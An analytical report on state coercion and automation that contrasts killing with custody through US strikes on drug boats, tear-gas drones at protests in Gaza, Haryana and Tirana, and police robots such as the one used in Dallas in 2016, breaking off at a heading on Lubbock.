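# Destructive and Custodial Coercion: How Far Machines Can Replace Police, Guards and Soldiers

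## The difference between killing people and holding them

States use force in two broad ways. They can kill people, injure them or frighten them away, and they can arrest people, search them, lock them up and govern the places where they live. Soldiers and police officers have usually done both, so people have seldom needed to name the difference. It matters more now because machines have taken over a good deal of the first kind of work and much less of the second. A missile can kill a man whom nobody on the attacking side has met, but handcuffing him, searching him and feeding him until a judge sees him has so far always required people to be physically present.

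### Two ways to stop a drug boat

The United States has both killed and detained people on suspected drug boats. For decades the US Coast Guard, which is a law-enforcement agency as well as a military service, was mainly responsible for stopping these boats. A cutter or a helicopter finds a fast boat and signals it to stop. If the crew keep going, a marksman in the helicopter may shoot out the engines. A small team then boards the boat, questions the crew, checks where the boat is registered, searches it and tests what it finds. If the team finds drugs, it seizes them and detains the crew, who may be prosecuted in the United States or elsewhere. Turse (2025), in *The U.S. Has Now Killed More Than 200 People in Ongoing Spree*, describes arrest as the standard practice of the long American war on drugs.

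Since September 2025 the US military has been destroying such boats from the air. A strike on 5 December 2026 brought the number of dead to at least 248, according to the Associated Press report *US military kills 2 in strike on alleged drug boat in Caribbean* (2026). Inquisitr's *US military kills 6 in Caribbean strike on alleged drug-trafficking boat* (2026) lists the previous strike, on 30 November, as the 73rd that the military had disclosed. That makes 74 strikes, with an average of a little over three deaths each. Death counts differ slightly between sources. On 30 November the news agency UPI reported 249 and the Associated Press 246. President Trump says that the country is in an "armed conflict" with drug cartels. Democratic lawmakers and military legal scholars call the strikes extrajudicial killings because, as Turse reports their argument, a military may not deliberately target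 civilians, even suspected criminals, who pose no imminent threat of violence.

Few people have survived the US strikes on alleged drug boats. *US strike on an alleged drug boat kills 2, leaves 6 survivors* (Toropin, 2026) recounts that the first attack killed nine people at once, and that two men clung to the wreckage until a second strike killed them. A strike on 16 June 2026 left two survivors. The military notified the Coast Guard, which suspended its search a day later after finding no sign of survivors or debris. Another strike that month left six survivors, and when Toropin wrote it was unclear whether anyone had rescued them. By late August, Turse's running tally listed three survivors in 67 strikes. It lists eight dead for 21 June, the sum of Toropin's two dead and six survivors, so it seems to count the six among the dead even though they were alive when the military last saw them.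 A missile cannot pick up survivors at sea, so they need someone to come and get them.

When a government boards a boat, it learns who is on it. After the strike of 30 November, Southern Command, which runs US military operations in Latin America, called the six dead "narco-terrorists" but gave no names or nationalities and did not say what drugs they were carrying, as Inquisitr noted. It may know more than it has published, but blowing up and sinking a boat leaves little for a laboratory to test and kills the people who could have said who hired them and who was waiting for the cargo. Prosecutors commonly offer captured crews leniency in return for that sort of testimony. If the crew are put on trial, a defence lawyer can also challenge the accusation. Somebody may discover during the boarding, the laboratory tests, the questioning or the trial that the crew were fishing.

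In November 2026 a group of Ecuadorian fishermen sued the Trump administration over an attack on their boat on 17 March. According to ABC News' *Fishermen from Ecuador sue Trump administration over boat strike* (2026), they allege that the Ecuadorian authorities inspected the boat for three hours that day and cleared it, and that American drones then set it on fire, seriously burning two of the men. They say the crew jumped into the sea, got into small emergency boats and made for a ship flying US flags, where men in uniform tied their hands, put hoods over their heads and held them for about 24 hours with little water and no food. The Pentagon and the White House did not immediately respond to requests for comment, and no court has yet tested the allegations. *Mysterious bomb-dropping drones sank their fishing boats, survivors say* (Rios and Schmitz, 2026) reports similar accounts from two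 Ecuadorian crews, who described small explosive-laden drones launched by armed foreigners that March.

If the fishermen are right, the same boat was both struck and detained on the same day, and detention, though slower, led to the right answer. The fishermen can sue because they survived. Relatives of two Trinidadians killed in the strikes brought the other suit, and a court can offer them at most money and a finding.

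### Destructive and custodial coercion

*Destructive coercion* means controlling people by killing them, injuring them or driving them off, or by threatening to. *Custodial coercion* means controlling people by seizing and holding them or the place where they live. Its four tasks are arrest, search, detention and holding territory.

The simplest way to tell custodial from destructive coercion is by what the state has afterwards. Custodial coercion leaves a living person or an inhabited place under the state's control, so it can choose what to do next, such as whether to question, charge, punish, exchange or release the person. Destructive coercion leaves a corpse, an injured person whom the state does not hold, or an empty street.

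Calling coercion destructive or custodial doesn't imply that it is right or wrong. Custody can be vile. Torturers nearly always work on people in custody, and the worst of what the fishermen allege, apart from the burns, happened after their capture. Destructive coercion can be lawful, as when a soldier shoots an enemy in battle. Custody usually depends on the ability to hurt people, since an arresting officer usually has a weapon in reserve, but firing a missile doesn't require a prison. A government can therefore become much better at destruction without gaining any ability to hold people, and long-range weapons tend to have this effect.

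### What the four tasks demand

Custodial work has five requirements that killing at a distance mostly lacks. It requires physical contact, keeping the subject alive, time, judgment about a particular person, and the ability to undo what was done. The four tasks differ in how much they depend on each of these.

**Arrest** means taking a living person into custody, which requires officers to physically reach and restrain them. People run, lock doors, go limp, fight, or stand behind their children, and officers have to overcome this with little enough force that the person survives. This limit makes arrest harder than killing. A large enough bomb still kills its target if it lands two metres away, and the attacker doesn't need to keep the target alive. Officers also have to judge whether the person is the one named on the warrant, whether he is reaching for a phone or a gun, and whether he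 has stopped resisting. The physical part of an arrest may last only a minute, and officers can release someone they arrested by mistake.

**Search** means examining a person, home, vehicle or vessel for hidden things. It depends least on a living subject, since officers can search an empty flat, but the flat must still be standing. Much of the work is manual (opening, lifting, unscrewing, feeling along seams), though scanners and software that reads the contents of phones do some of it without touching anybody. Officers need judgment when they find something odd. The newsletter writer Sellers (2026) reports in *The Fishermen Who Survived Trump’s Boat War Are Taking Him to Court* that some of the crew on the Ecuadorian boat did not match the departure manifest. The mismatch could have meant that smugglers were using a false crew list, or that the skipper had replaced a few deckhands before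 leaving port, which is Sellers's explanation. The inspectors were on board and could ask, and they let the boat go.

**Detention** means keeping a person in custody over time, whether for an hour in a van or for thirty years in a prison. Walls and locks do most of the holding, and in that sense people mechanised detention long ago. But holding people over time creates other work. Prisoners eat, fall ill, attack one another and try to kill themselves, and somebody has to notice and go in. Somebody also has to keep track of who each prisoner is, why he is there and when he should leave. The fishermen's account suggests how fast this work grows, since dealing with one fishing crew occupied two countries and several institutions for about two weeks. After their day with the Americans, the fishermen spent seven days on a Salvadoran ship, which took them to El Salvador. Most then went to a centre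 for migrants and two to a hospital, and all of them had flown home by the end of March.

Detention is only partly reversible. A government can free and compensate a prisoner it held by mistake, but it cannot return the lost years, and some prisoners die before anyone finds the mistake. Unlike a lethal strike, custody allows a mistake to be corrected while the prisoner is alive, but it does not guarantee that this will happen.

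**Holding territory** means staying in a place and continually deciding who may enter, move and act there. It involves a whole population, and contact comes in short episodes, at a checkpoint or a front door. Each requires small judgments, such as whether a van may pass or a shop may open. Holding a place is different from denying it to others. A minefield can keep people out, but it cannot let a doctor through and turn a gunman back. Denial works by killing people who enter and frightening others away, so it is a form of destructive coercion, however long it lasts.

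Of the four, this one has historically required the most labour. The political scientist Erik Gartzke thinks that the labour cost of military occupation helped to end European colonialism. In *Blood and robots* (Gartzke 2019), an article on how remotely piloted vehicles change the politics of violence, he remarks that heavy bombers and submarines are "pretty poor at crowd control". On his account, governments found it cheaper to leave governing to local dictators.

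### Threats, crowds and borderline cases

Much destructive coercion works through deterrence, which makes people the state never touches afraid of what would follow if they acted. Southern Command posted a video of the boat vanishing in an explosion on 5 December, and other crews can watch it. Whether such videos keep them in port is hard to establish. US overdose deaths have been falling, but the Associated Press reports that the decline has lasted more than two years, so it began before the first strike. The AP attributes the decline partly to the overdose-reversing drug naloxone and to wider treatment. Fentanyl, the drug behind most of the deaths, typically comes overland from Mexico in any case.

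Fear of prison also deters people, and this threat is custodial. It depends on the state's ability to carry it out. If a government could no longer find and arrest people, its threats of imprisonment would lose credibility within months, and it would have to threaten something it could still do.

Dispersal means making a crowd leave a place without taking anyone into custody. Police do it with horses, water cannon, batons and tear gas. Tear gas is a less-lethal weapon, meant to hurt or incapacitate people without killing them, though it can still kill. Dispersal is destructive even when it causes nothing worse than sore eyes, because it works by hurting people and driving them away. The police do not learn who was there, and the same people can come back the next evening.

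Gartzke makes the same point about soldiers. Incapacitating an enemy could be as effective as killing him, but something must then be done with him, because he will wake up and may fight again if he is sent back to his own lines during the war. A weapon that knocks people down without killing them therefore creates custodial work without doing any of it.

Cases in which a threat of death leads to a living person's capture are harder to classify. Suppose that an armed drone hovers over a man in a field and he puts up his hands. The drone has only made a destructive threat, and if nobody comes for him and its battery runs low, he can lower his hands and walk off. Suppose instead that the drone herds him along a road to a place where guards are waiting. The drone has then done the part of the arrest in which officers would have had to approach an armed man, and the guards do the rest. It seems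 best to call the whole sequence custodial, because the state ends up with the man, and to specify which steps the machine performed. Similarly, a Coast Guard marksman who shoots out a boat's engines uses destructive force so that a boarding team can take the crew into custody.

A siege is harder to classify as killing or holding. Troops who surround a town and shoot anyone leaving it confine the inhabitants without physically handling them. But they don't control who opens a shop or calls a meeting inside. They have few of the powers that detention gives, and to get the rest they have to enter the town.

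### Schelling's and Gartzke's distinctions

Two older distinctions are easily confused with this one. The economist Thomas Schelling opened *Arms and Influence* (1966), a book on military strategy in the nuclear age, by separating brute force from coercion. A state uses brute force to take what it wants, and coercion to make someone hand it over by threatening to hurt him if he refuses. Brute force succeeds through use, whereas the power to hurt works best when the state holds it in reserve. The success of brute force depends on the enemy's strength, while the success of coercion depends on what the enemy cares about.

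Schelling asked whether the victim gets a choice. That is a separate question from whether the victim is destroyed or held, since a state can do either with or without the victim's compliance.

| | Brute force (the target's choice does not matter) | Coercion in Schelling's sense (the target complies) |
|---|---|---|
| **Destructive** | Sinking a boat so that its cargo never lands | Sinking a boat so that other crews stay in port |
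| **Custodial** | Dragging a struggling man into a cell | Summoning a man who comes because officers would otherwise fetch him |

Schelling grouped exterminating people with confining them because neither requires their agreement. That grouping is sensible in a theory of bargaining between states, but it hides the main difficulty in working out what machines can do, because the two acts require very different equipment. This report also uses the word "coercion" differently from Schelling, who would not apply it to dragging a man into a cell. Here it has its everyday political sense of any force or threat of force that a state uses to control people.

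Gartzke separates conquest from coercion. Conquest means physically taking property or territory, or subjugating people, while coercion means persuading others to do as one wishes without directly controlling them. In his example, a mugger who demands money and lets the victim decide whether to hand it over is using coercion, even if he hurts the victim. If he instead knocks the victim out and goes through his pockets, that is conquest. The second mugging looks a lot like an officer's rough search, and conquest is closer to custody than brute force is. But Gartzke also counts evicting or murdering a territory's inhabitants as conquest. His term therefore covers both clearing a valley of its people, which is destructive coercion in the sense used here, and ruling the valley with the people still in it, which is custodial.

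His distinction is still useful for what it implies about violence from a distance. Bombing wrecked a number of Saddam Hussein's palaces in the First Gulf War but did not get Iraq out of Kuwait, because as long as the coalition relied on coercion, the decision to leave was Saddam's. "Victory from the air requires the active assistance of the loser," Gartzke writes. A government that could only destroy would have the same problem with its own citizens. It could try to frighten an organiser into stopping, but if that failed, it could stop her only by killing her. A government that can arrest her can put her in a cell, which stops her organising whether or not she agrees to. She is also still alive to name others or sign a confession. Gartzke notes that nobody can conquer an idea, and holding her does not change her opinions, but it does let the government control where she is.

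### Who does the work

Whether people or machines do all this matters partly because people don't always obey their superiors. An *enforcer* is a person who carries out coercion for a state, such as a police officer, soldier, prison guard or militia member. Enforcers can refuse orders, call in sick, lose the paperwork, arrive late or change sides. *Defection* covers all of these, including the slow and deniable forms that soldiers in Seoul and Dhaka showed in 2024. Custodial coercion is especially exposed to defection because it takes many people and puts them close to those they control. A handful of crews can sink 74 boats, but holding a city takes thousands of people who stand in its streets, hear what residents shout at them and in some cases have cousins there. Rulers have always had to keep such people paid and at least partly persuaded, which gives enforcers some say in what a ruler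 can do.

Gartzke expects machines to weaken that constraint because automated ground systems could patrol and do other routine work of occupation for much less than reliable human occupiers cost. If machines make it cheaper to compel people abroad, they also make it cheaper to repress people at home. He thinks democracy exists partly because large populations are difficult to coerce, so easier coercion might work against it, though he calls this last step highly speculative. The earlier steps also need checking. Patrolling is the part of occupation most like what drones already do, and Gartzke says little about who would make the arrests, search the houses or run the jails.

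Actual cases can help fill that gap. Some involve remote-controlled machines, which a person steers from a distance, and others involve machines that are to some degree autonomous, choosing their own actions within a task someone has given them. Both kinds of case can show which steps of an arrest, search, detention or occupation the machine performed and which still required people. Repression is a state's coercion of its own population to prevent or punish opposition. If machines can kill and disperse people, but custody still requires people who might refuse, how much repression could a government carry out without those people?

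## Tear gas dropped from drones: Gaza, the Punjab–Haryana border and Tirana

Tear gas is usually CS, a powder that a burning canister spreads as a cloud. It stings the eyes, skin and airways badly enough that most people leave, and outdoors the effects usually wear off within an hour. Police have long thrown it by hand or fired it from launchers, which requires standing fairly close to the crowd. A drone can carry canisters over the police line and drop them in the middle or at the back of a crowd while its pilot stays out of range of stones.

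Israeli forces dropped tear gas from drones at the Gaza fence in 2018, and police in the Indian state of Haryana did the same to marching farmers in February 2024. Police in Tirana, the capital of Albania, appear to have done so on 28 November 2026. The Israeli and Indian drones were remote-controlled, and nothing suggests that the Albanian ones chose their own targets. In each place the drones were used alongside a large force on the ground, and the crowd either stayed or came back.

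### Gaza, 2018

In March 2018 the Lebanese channel Al Mayadeen broadcast footage of a drone releasing gas over Palestinians near the fence between Gaza and Israel. Kobi Shabtai, who commanded Israel's Border Police, told Israeli television that the equipment kept troops out of danger and let them reach new places. On 30 March Palestinians began the Great March of Return, a series of mostly weekly demonstrations along the fence. Israeli operators used drones to drop tear gas canisters among the demonstrators.

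The drones supplemented a force that relied mainly on rifles. Before the first march Gadi Eisenkot, the army's chief of staff, said he had deployed more than 100 sharpshooters. A United Nations commission of inquiry reported in 2019 that Israeli forces had killed 183 demonstrators and wounded 6,106 with live ammunition between 30 March and the end of 2018. Bullet fragments, rubber-coated bullets and direct hits from gas canisters injured another 3,098. The commission did not separate canisters dropped by drones from those fired by soldiers, so the number of these injuries caused by drones is unknown. Four Israeli soldiers were injured at the demonstrations.

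Demonstrators burned tyres to make a smokescreen, held onions to their faces against the gas and aimed slingshots at the drones. They came back most Fridays until the end of 2019. Soldiers detained some people who got through the fence but did not go into Gaza to arrest the rest. Israel mainly wanted to keep the crowd away from the fence. Gas could push people back for an afternoon but could not stop them from returning a week later, and soldiers shot many of those who did.

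### Shambhu, February 2024

In February 2024 farmers from Punjab set out for Delhi to demand a legal guarantee of minimum prices for their crops. Haryana lies between the two, and its government blocked the highway at Shambhu, on the state border, with concrete, barbed wire and spikes. When farmers tried to get through on 13 February, Haryana police fired tear gas from the ground and dropped more from drones flown by their own operators. Indian newspapers described this use of drones as a first for the country. India's Border Security Force, which manufactures tear gas, had unveiled a drone-mounted launcher in 2022.

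Haryana had deployed 114 companies across the state, 64 paramilitary and 50 from its own police. A company has roughly a hundred members, so the total was more than 10,000, though only some of them were at Shambhu. After the first day, the police counted 24 injured officers, while Sarwan Singh Pandher, one of the farmers' leaders, said about 60 farmers were injured. Eight days later, a 21-year-old farmer, Shubhkaran Singh, died of a head wound at Khanauri, another blocked crossing. Farmers said that police had shot him.

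The farmers smothered canisters with wet sacks and wore goggles. Some flew kites to tangle the strings in the drones' rotors. A Punjab government official in Patiala, the district next to Shambhu, wrote to his counterpart in Haryana to complain that the drones were crossing the state line. Haryana's officers had no authority in Punjab and had to stop at the border, but their drones could gas people on the other side.

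Barricades and gas kept the march out of Haryana, but the farmers camped on the highway for 13 months. In December 2024 groups of them tried again to walk to Delhi and were tear-gassed again. Punjab's government had protested about the drones, but its police ended the camp on 19 March 2025. They detained the leaders on their way back from talks, took hundreds of farmers into custody and pulled down the tents and stages with earthmovers.

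### Tirana, 28 November 2026

The Albanian protests began in late May 2026 in opposition to a luxury resort on the southern coast linked to an investment firm founded by Jared Kushner, President Trump's son-in-law. Students joined in September with demands about education and living standards, and the movement came to call for Prime Minister Edi Rama's resignation. ABC News' *Clashes erupt in Albania's capital* (2026) reports that thousands of people gathered in Tirana on 28 November, the anniversary of Albanian independence. The march started peacefully, but small masked groups later broke away. They smashed ministry windows, attacked street cameras with wooden sticks and threw rocks and Molotov cocktails at the police, who responded with tear gas and water cannon.

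24 Orë's *Shikoni pamjet* (2026) puts the number of police at nearly 2,000. The outlet is openly hostile to Rama, and its headline that day described Tirana as under the heel of his police state, so the figure needs some caution. But the police had a lot to cover, guarding the government buildings and checking vehicles on the main roads in and out of the capital.

Just before four o'clock in the afternoon, Oslobođenje's *Sukobi u Tirani na Dan nezavisnosti* (2026) reported that people were sharing footage of drones with tear gas. By about that time, the protesters had withdrawn to Skanderbeg Square, the city's main square, while a police water cannon was still spraying, according to 24 Orë's *Dronët me gaz lotsjellës* (2026). 24 Orë's *Tymi mbulon sheshin "Skënderbej", policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët* (2026) reported that they were still holding their positions there at five o'clock.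 Because gas and water were also coming from the ground, it is hard to attribute any particular retreat to the drones.

The police published arrest figures and a count of their own injured. Pressorg24's *В Албании силовики применили дроны для сбрасывания гранат со слезоточивым газом* (2026), a repost of a Ukrainian agency story, noted on the evening of 29 November that there was no official confirmation of drone use, and wrote only that the security forces had "probably" used them. The evidence is still fairly strong. It consists of footage, reports from several outlets, a photograph of a downed device and a letter from the Ombudsman, whose office had monitors out that day. The letter lists gas thrown from drones among the weapons that the police must account for. None of this establishes who flew the drones, from where, or how many there were.

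Pressorg24 places the event on 29 November, whereas Oslobođenje and the Albanian press reported it on 28 November. The first reported use was on the 28th, but both dates may be right. Protesters gathered again outside the prime minister's office at noon on the 29th, Liberation Day. A report from the Kosovan outlet Koha.net, carried in fax.al's *Përshkallëzohet protesta në Tiranë, hidhet gazlotjsellës nga droni* (2026), describes gas falling from a drone that day too.

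One drone came down, and Gazeta Shqip's *Teknologji izraelite për hedhjen e gazit lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve?* published a photograph of its equipment the same evening. The electronic board is marked "SPECRYS – Crystal Grating Technology" and has a label with the serial number SN 304. The newspaper connects the name with Specrys Ltd, an Israeli company that a case study on Gaza and Israel links to tear-gas drones. The case study is part of *Lethal in Disguise*, a project on crowd-control weapons by Physicians for Human Rights and the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations.

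The photograph is a good lead, but the words on the board do not by themselves describe a gas dispenser, since a grating is normally an optical component. The serial number and maker's name do not show how many devices Albania owns, who sold this one or when. Gazeta Shqip asked the police for the contract, the price, the number of systems and the protocol for dropping gas on a crowd that includes peaceful protesters, journalists and passers-by.

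On 29 November Albania's Ombudsman, the People's Advocate, told the Tirana police to preserve all recordings of the operation, including drone video and radio traffic. MCN TV's *Plumba gome dhe gaz në protestë* (2026) reports that the office also asked who ordered the force and under what rules, and requested the time, place, order and warning for each weapon, including drone gas. The office had been investigating the policing of protests for months, so its need to ask suggests that no clear published rule covers gas dropped from the air.

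Albania's Ombudsman had already complained of a lack of protocols for tear gas before there were any reports of drones dropping it. The complaint appeared in its *23 March 2026 Preliminary Report Of The People's Advocate* (2026), on an opposition protest that month. In November the Ombudsman reminded the police that Albanian law allows force only when it is necessary and proportionate. That standard applies to drones as well as batons, but it does not specify how high a pilot must fly or whom to warn. The office promised a report to parliament in December and said it would publish the police's reply or disclose that there was none.

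Injury counts rose during the afternoon, which explains much of the disagreement between reports. At two o'clock the health ministry counted eight people in hospital (five protesters, two journalists and a police officer), according to Anadolu Agency's *8 injured, 3 arrested as protesters clash with police in Albanian capital* (2026). Medical teams had treated three more protesters on the spot. A later tally in 24 Orë's *Rëndohet bilanci nga protesta e dhunshme në Tiranë* (2026) reached 19, including six officers and four media workers. The police then reported 17 injured officers, and the Ombudsman counted six injured journalists. Pressorg24, citing local media, gives a total of 61 but does not make clear whether this covers one day or two. *Protests in Albania, Tirana is burning* (2026), from OBCT, a research centre on the Balkans and Caucasus, reports dozens injured over the weekend and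 one protester in hospital in critical condition. No official total reconciles these figures, so they support no estimate more precise than about 60 injured, perhaps over two days.

The arrest figures are firmer because they come from police announcements, and they show that the crowd came back twice. *Tensione në protestën e 29 nëntorit, dhjetëra persona përballen me procedime penale* (2026), a fax.al collection of headlines from the Albanian press, gives the figures for the first two days. 24 Orë's *Akte dhune në protestën e 30 nëntorit në Tiranë* (2026) gives those for the third.

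| Protest | Arrested | Others facing proceedings or fines |
|---|---|---|
| 28 November | 12 (3 by early afternoon) | 19 facing proceedings |
| 29 November | 9 or 10, depending on the outlet | 17 facing proceedings |
| 30 November | 10 | 2 fines of 500,000 lekë |

### Was Albania the first in Europe?

*Shqipëria, vendi i parë në Evropë që thyen tabunë* (Burimi, 2026), a 24 Orë commentary from the day after the protest, called Albania the first country in Europe to break the taboo on tear-gas drones. The claim could well be true, but proving it would require ruling out earlier use by every other police force in Europe, and police do not always announce such purchases. The Albanian public seems to have learned of its police's drones when one fell to the ground. It would be safer to call Tirana the first widely reported case in Europe.

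Albania was not the first European country to use drones to disperse a crowd. Vedomosti's *Полиция Франции использует беспилотники против участников демонстраций* (2026) reported on 5 November that French police would use drones to disperse people who stayed after that day's demonstration officially ended. Some police drones carry only a loudspeaker. In March 2020, during the first coronavirus lockdown, police in Nice used one to tell people to go home.

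A loudspeaker drone is the mildest machine that police can send at a crowd, since it only delivers an order. People who obey it do so because they expect officers to follow. It can also make dispersal fairer by making warnings easier to hear. French law generally requires two formal warnings before police break up a gathering by force, but people at the back of a noisy crowd often cannot hear an officer with a megaphone. Gazeta Shqip reported that the gas drones in Tirana came without warning. A drone that can carry a canister can usually carry a speaker, so the police would have difficulty arguing that they had no means of warning the crowd.

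### What changes when gas comes from above

Drones mainly extend the reach of tear gas. An officer with a launcher can usually hit only the part of the crowd within about a hundred metres, which tends to include the people throwing things. A drone can reach the back, where people have often gone to avoid the fighting and where parents with children, older people, medics and journalists are more likely to be. Tear gas was always indiscriminate once released, but officers on the ground had to start with the people in front of them.

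A drone's reach also affects where people can flee. Gas fired from the police line pushes a crowd away from the police, but gas dropped behind the crowd can push it towards them or into a side street too narrow for it. In the worst recent tear gas disaster, which did not involve drones, Indonesian police fired gas inside the Kanjuruhan football stadium in October 2022, spectators rushed for the exits, and 135 people died. A drone pilot looking down at a whole square might see a blocked exit that officers at street level would miss, but might equally see only smoke on a small screen.

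*Lethal in Disguise 2* (March 2023), by Physicians for Human Rights and its partners, counted more than 119,000 people injured by tear gas and other chemical irritants worldwide since 2015, and about 2,000 injured by rubber bullets and similar projectiles. We can infer little from the larger figure about how dangerous a single exposure is, because nobody knows how many people were exposed without being injured. A 2017 review by Rohini Haar and colleagues is more useful on severity. It found two deaths and 58 permanent disabilities among 5,131 injured people, and classed 8.7% of the injuries as severe. Neither work reports injuries from drone-dropped gas separately, so any estimate of the extra risk has to rely on what doctors know about gas and canisters in general.

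The canister itself can cause serious injury. Ignoring air resistance, a 200-gram canister dropped from 20 metres lands at √(2 × 9.8 × 20), or just under 20 metres a second, with about 39 joules of energy. A full one-litre bottle dropped from four metres carries about the same. The canister would tend to strike the top of the head, and a person looking ahead at a police line would not see it coming. A launcher fires canisters several times faster, and energy rises with the square of speed, so a direct shot at close range is much more dangerous.

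The Ombudsman's monitors spoke to four protesters in hospital in Tirana, all of whom said rubber bullets had hit them. One had a bruised and closed left eye. Another had a stitched head wound and said he had also been shot in the forehead with a gas cartridge at close range. MCN TV's account of the visit attributes none of these injuries to a drone. In *Abdullah Yaşa v. Turkey* (2013), the case of a 13-year-old boy struck in the face by a canister, the European Court of Human Rights held that firing canisters straight at people is not acceptable police work, that firing them in a high arc generally is, and that states need detailed rules on the subject. Dropping a canister from a drone is somewhere between the two, because nobody aims it at a face but it comes straight down on whoever is underneath.

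It may also be harder to find out who was responsible. A victim can sometimes identify an officer on the ground by a face, a number or a place in the line, though this often fails. The Ombudsman's letter includes a question about how the Tirana police identify their officers in the field. In *Ataykaya v. Turkey* (2014), the same court dealt with a man killed by a tear-gas canister, and the authorities could not identify the shooter because the officers had worn balaclavas. Nobody in a crowd can see a drone pilot, but drones commonly record video, position and time, which a hand-thrown grenade does not. If the police keep those records and hand them over, drone gas could be easier to investigate than ordinary gas, which is presumably why the Ombudsman asked for the footage within a day.

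### The police case and the objections to it

The police case still rests mainly on Shabtai's two reasons, safety and reach. The safety argument is a serious one. Protesters in Tirana threw Molotov cocktails, which can kill, and an officer who has to walk towards the protesters to use gas is in real danger. A frightened officer at close quarters is also more likely to misuse a weapon. If gas from the air breaks up a violent group early, the police may avoid a baton charge or something worse.

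This argument depends on drones replacing more dangerous methods, but so far police and soldiers have mostly used them alongside those methods. Israeli soldiers had gas drones and still shot thousands of people. In Tirana the police also used water cannon and gas from the ground on the same afternoon, and protesters reported rubber bullets. Officers were still hurt too, 17 in Tirana and 24 on the first day of the farmers' march. The numbers of people shot and officers hurt might have been higher without drones, but testing that would require comparing similar protests with and without them.

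Critics also worry that distance makes force too easy to use. An officer who would hesitate to throw gas at a family in front of him may hesitate less when he sees them only on a screen, and a commander who risks no officers has one less reason to wait. This is plausible, but it can't be confirmed or ruled out from these three cases, because all three forces were already using gas freely from the ground.

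### Rules for armed police drones

International rules on tear gas apply however it is delivered. In a 2020 general comment on peaceful assembly, the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, wrote that police should use tear gas on assemblies only as a last resort, after giving a spoken warning and a chance to leave. It also wrote that police must never use fully autonomous weapons that could kill participants without meaningful human control. Albania is a party to the treaty, so if, as reported, its police gave no warning before dropping tear gas from drones, they fell short of the committee's standard, whatever Albanian rules may allow. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans riot-control agents as a method of warfare but permits them for law enforcement, so it does not stop police from putting them on drones.

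Some rules deal with the aircraft, such as a 2018 US federal law that forbids flying a drone carrying a dangerous weapon without permission from the aviation regulator. North Dakota had banned lethal weapons on police drones in 2015. The original bill would have banned less-lethal weapons too, but legislators removed that part after lobbying on behalf of the police, so the state became known as the first to allow police drones with tear gas or Tasers.

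Axon, the American company that makes the Taser, a weapon that incapacitates people with an electric shock, made the best-known attempt to build such a machine. In 2022 Axon asked its ethics board, a panel of outside experts, about a limited trial of a Taser drone for police, and the board voted eight to four against it. A few weeks later a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. On 2 June Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, announced that the company would develop remotely operated Taser drones to stop mass shootings, which might be installed in schools and elsewhere. Nine board members resigned. They objected that Axon had gone ahead without proper consultation, that the drones had little chance of stopping shootings, and that the plan would bring constant surveillance into schools. Axon paused the project.

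Unlike gas, which moves a crowd, the Taser drone would have dropped one chosen person to the ground, usually for a few seconds at a time. This would have helped with an arrest only if somebody was close enough to handcuff the person before they got up. Smith's drone would have saved an officer from facing a gunman's first shots, but the officer, or perhaps a ground robot, would still have had to arrive soon afterwards.

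### Who made the arrests

In Tirana on 28 November, police deployed nearly 2,000 officers and arrested 12 people from a crowd of thousands. If that figure is right, there were more than 160 officers for each arrest, though most of them were guarding buildings and holding lines. Cameras may have helped police identify people. One of those arrested was an 18-year-old whom police accused of throwing a Molotov cocktail, and a video circulated with the story. Police can also use drones to locate protesters, as they did in Bangladesh in 2024, but officers still had to arrest the 18-year-old in person.

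On an earlier evening, 15 October, the Tirana police used large amounts of gas and water to disperse young protesters. Gazeta Shqip's *Gaz lotsjellës dhe ujë me presion ndaj protestuesve, pamje shqetësuese* reports that the same evening several people in plain clothes, with no visible identification, seized a man in the street and forced him into a van. Nobody had publicly identified them when the article was written. A drone could have dropped the gas with much the same result, but forcing the man into the van took several people.

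The drones themselves needed officers nearby in case they crashed. *Rrëzohet droni i policisë* (Gashi, 2026) describes officers stepping in to keep approaching protesters away from a police surveillance drone that had crashed on the main boulevard at an earlier protest. On 28 November the police failed to keep a drone from protesters, which led to the photograph of the board marked SPECRYS. The gas may have cleared some ground that weekend, but protesters were back in front of the prime minister's office by noon the next day, and the police again had to deploy lines of officers, water cannon and vans.

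## Police robots and the physical act of arrest

The British Army began using a remote-controlled robot called Wheelbarrow on car bombs in Northern Ireland in 1972. Police bomb squads later bought similar machines, with tracks or wheels, cameras and a mechanical arm, and also found them useful for approaching armed people. An officer steers the robot from behind cover, and if somebody shoots it, the department loses only equipment. Police in Dallas, Texas, used one to kill a man during a standoff in 2016. In a 2024 standoff in Lubbock, Texas, officers used one to help capture a man alive.

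### Dallas, July 2016

On the evening of 7 July 2016, Micah Johnson, an Army Reserve veteran, opened fire on police at the end of a peaceful march in downtown Dallas. He killed five officers and ended up behind a corner on the second floor of El Centro College. Police negotiator Larry Gordon talked with him for four hours from about nine metres away, with only drywall between them, according to Police1's *Inside the Dallas ambush*, which is based on an interview with Gordon. The officers who were there describe a hallway, though KERA News' *Dallas Officers Who Killed July 7 Gunman Face No Charges* (2018) puts Johnson in the college's parking garage.

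*Standoff* (Thompson, 2020) describes how the SWAT team and Jeremy Borchardt, one of its explosives specialists, considered several ways to end the standoff. Many officers had come without gas masks, and tear gas would probably have brought Johnson out shooting. The team could have fired heavy rifles through the wall, but they didn't know exactly where he was or whether the building was empty. One of their robots could hold a shotgun, but it moved slowly and Johnson might have disabled it before it fired. A robot carrying a bomb only had to get close. Borchardt's sergeant objected at first because the team normally used grams of explosive and Borchardt wanted about a pound (450 grams), enough for the shock wave to injure officers in a closed hallway.

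Police1 attributes the decision to the police chief, David Brown. BuzzFeed News' *How A College Became The Center Of The Dallas Attack* reports that Brown left the method to the SWAT leaders and told them not to bring down the building. Gordon then kept Johnson talking with open-ended questions while his colleagues moved the robot into position. They detonated the charge, killing Johnson. It was the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. 6abc's *Using Robot to Kill Cop-Shooting Suspect Was 'Last Resort,' Dallas PD Says* (2016) reports that the department identified the robot as a Remotec F-5, a bomb-disposal model.

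The main argument for using the bomb is that anyone who walked down that hallway would probably have died. Johnson had told Gordon he was finished talking and had hinted at explosives in the building. The argument against it is that the police had Johnson cornered, and he had no chance to change his mind once the bomb was beside him. Waiting might have worked, but Gordon thought Johnson had come to die and might charge the officers. A grand jury declined to bring charges in January 2018.

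Eiserer and Trahan (2022) reported six years later that police had also overlooked a professor and five students trapped in a classroom less than 30 metres from the blast, despite repeated emergency calls. The team had rejected the rifles partly because they weren't sure the building was empty, but the bomb carried some of the same risk to anyone inside.

### Lubbock, September 2024

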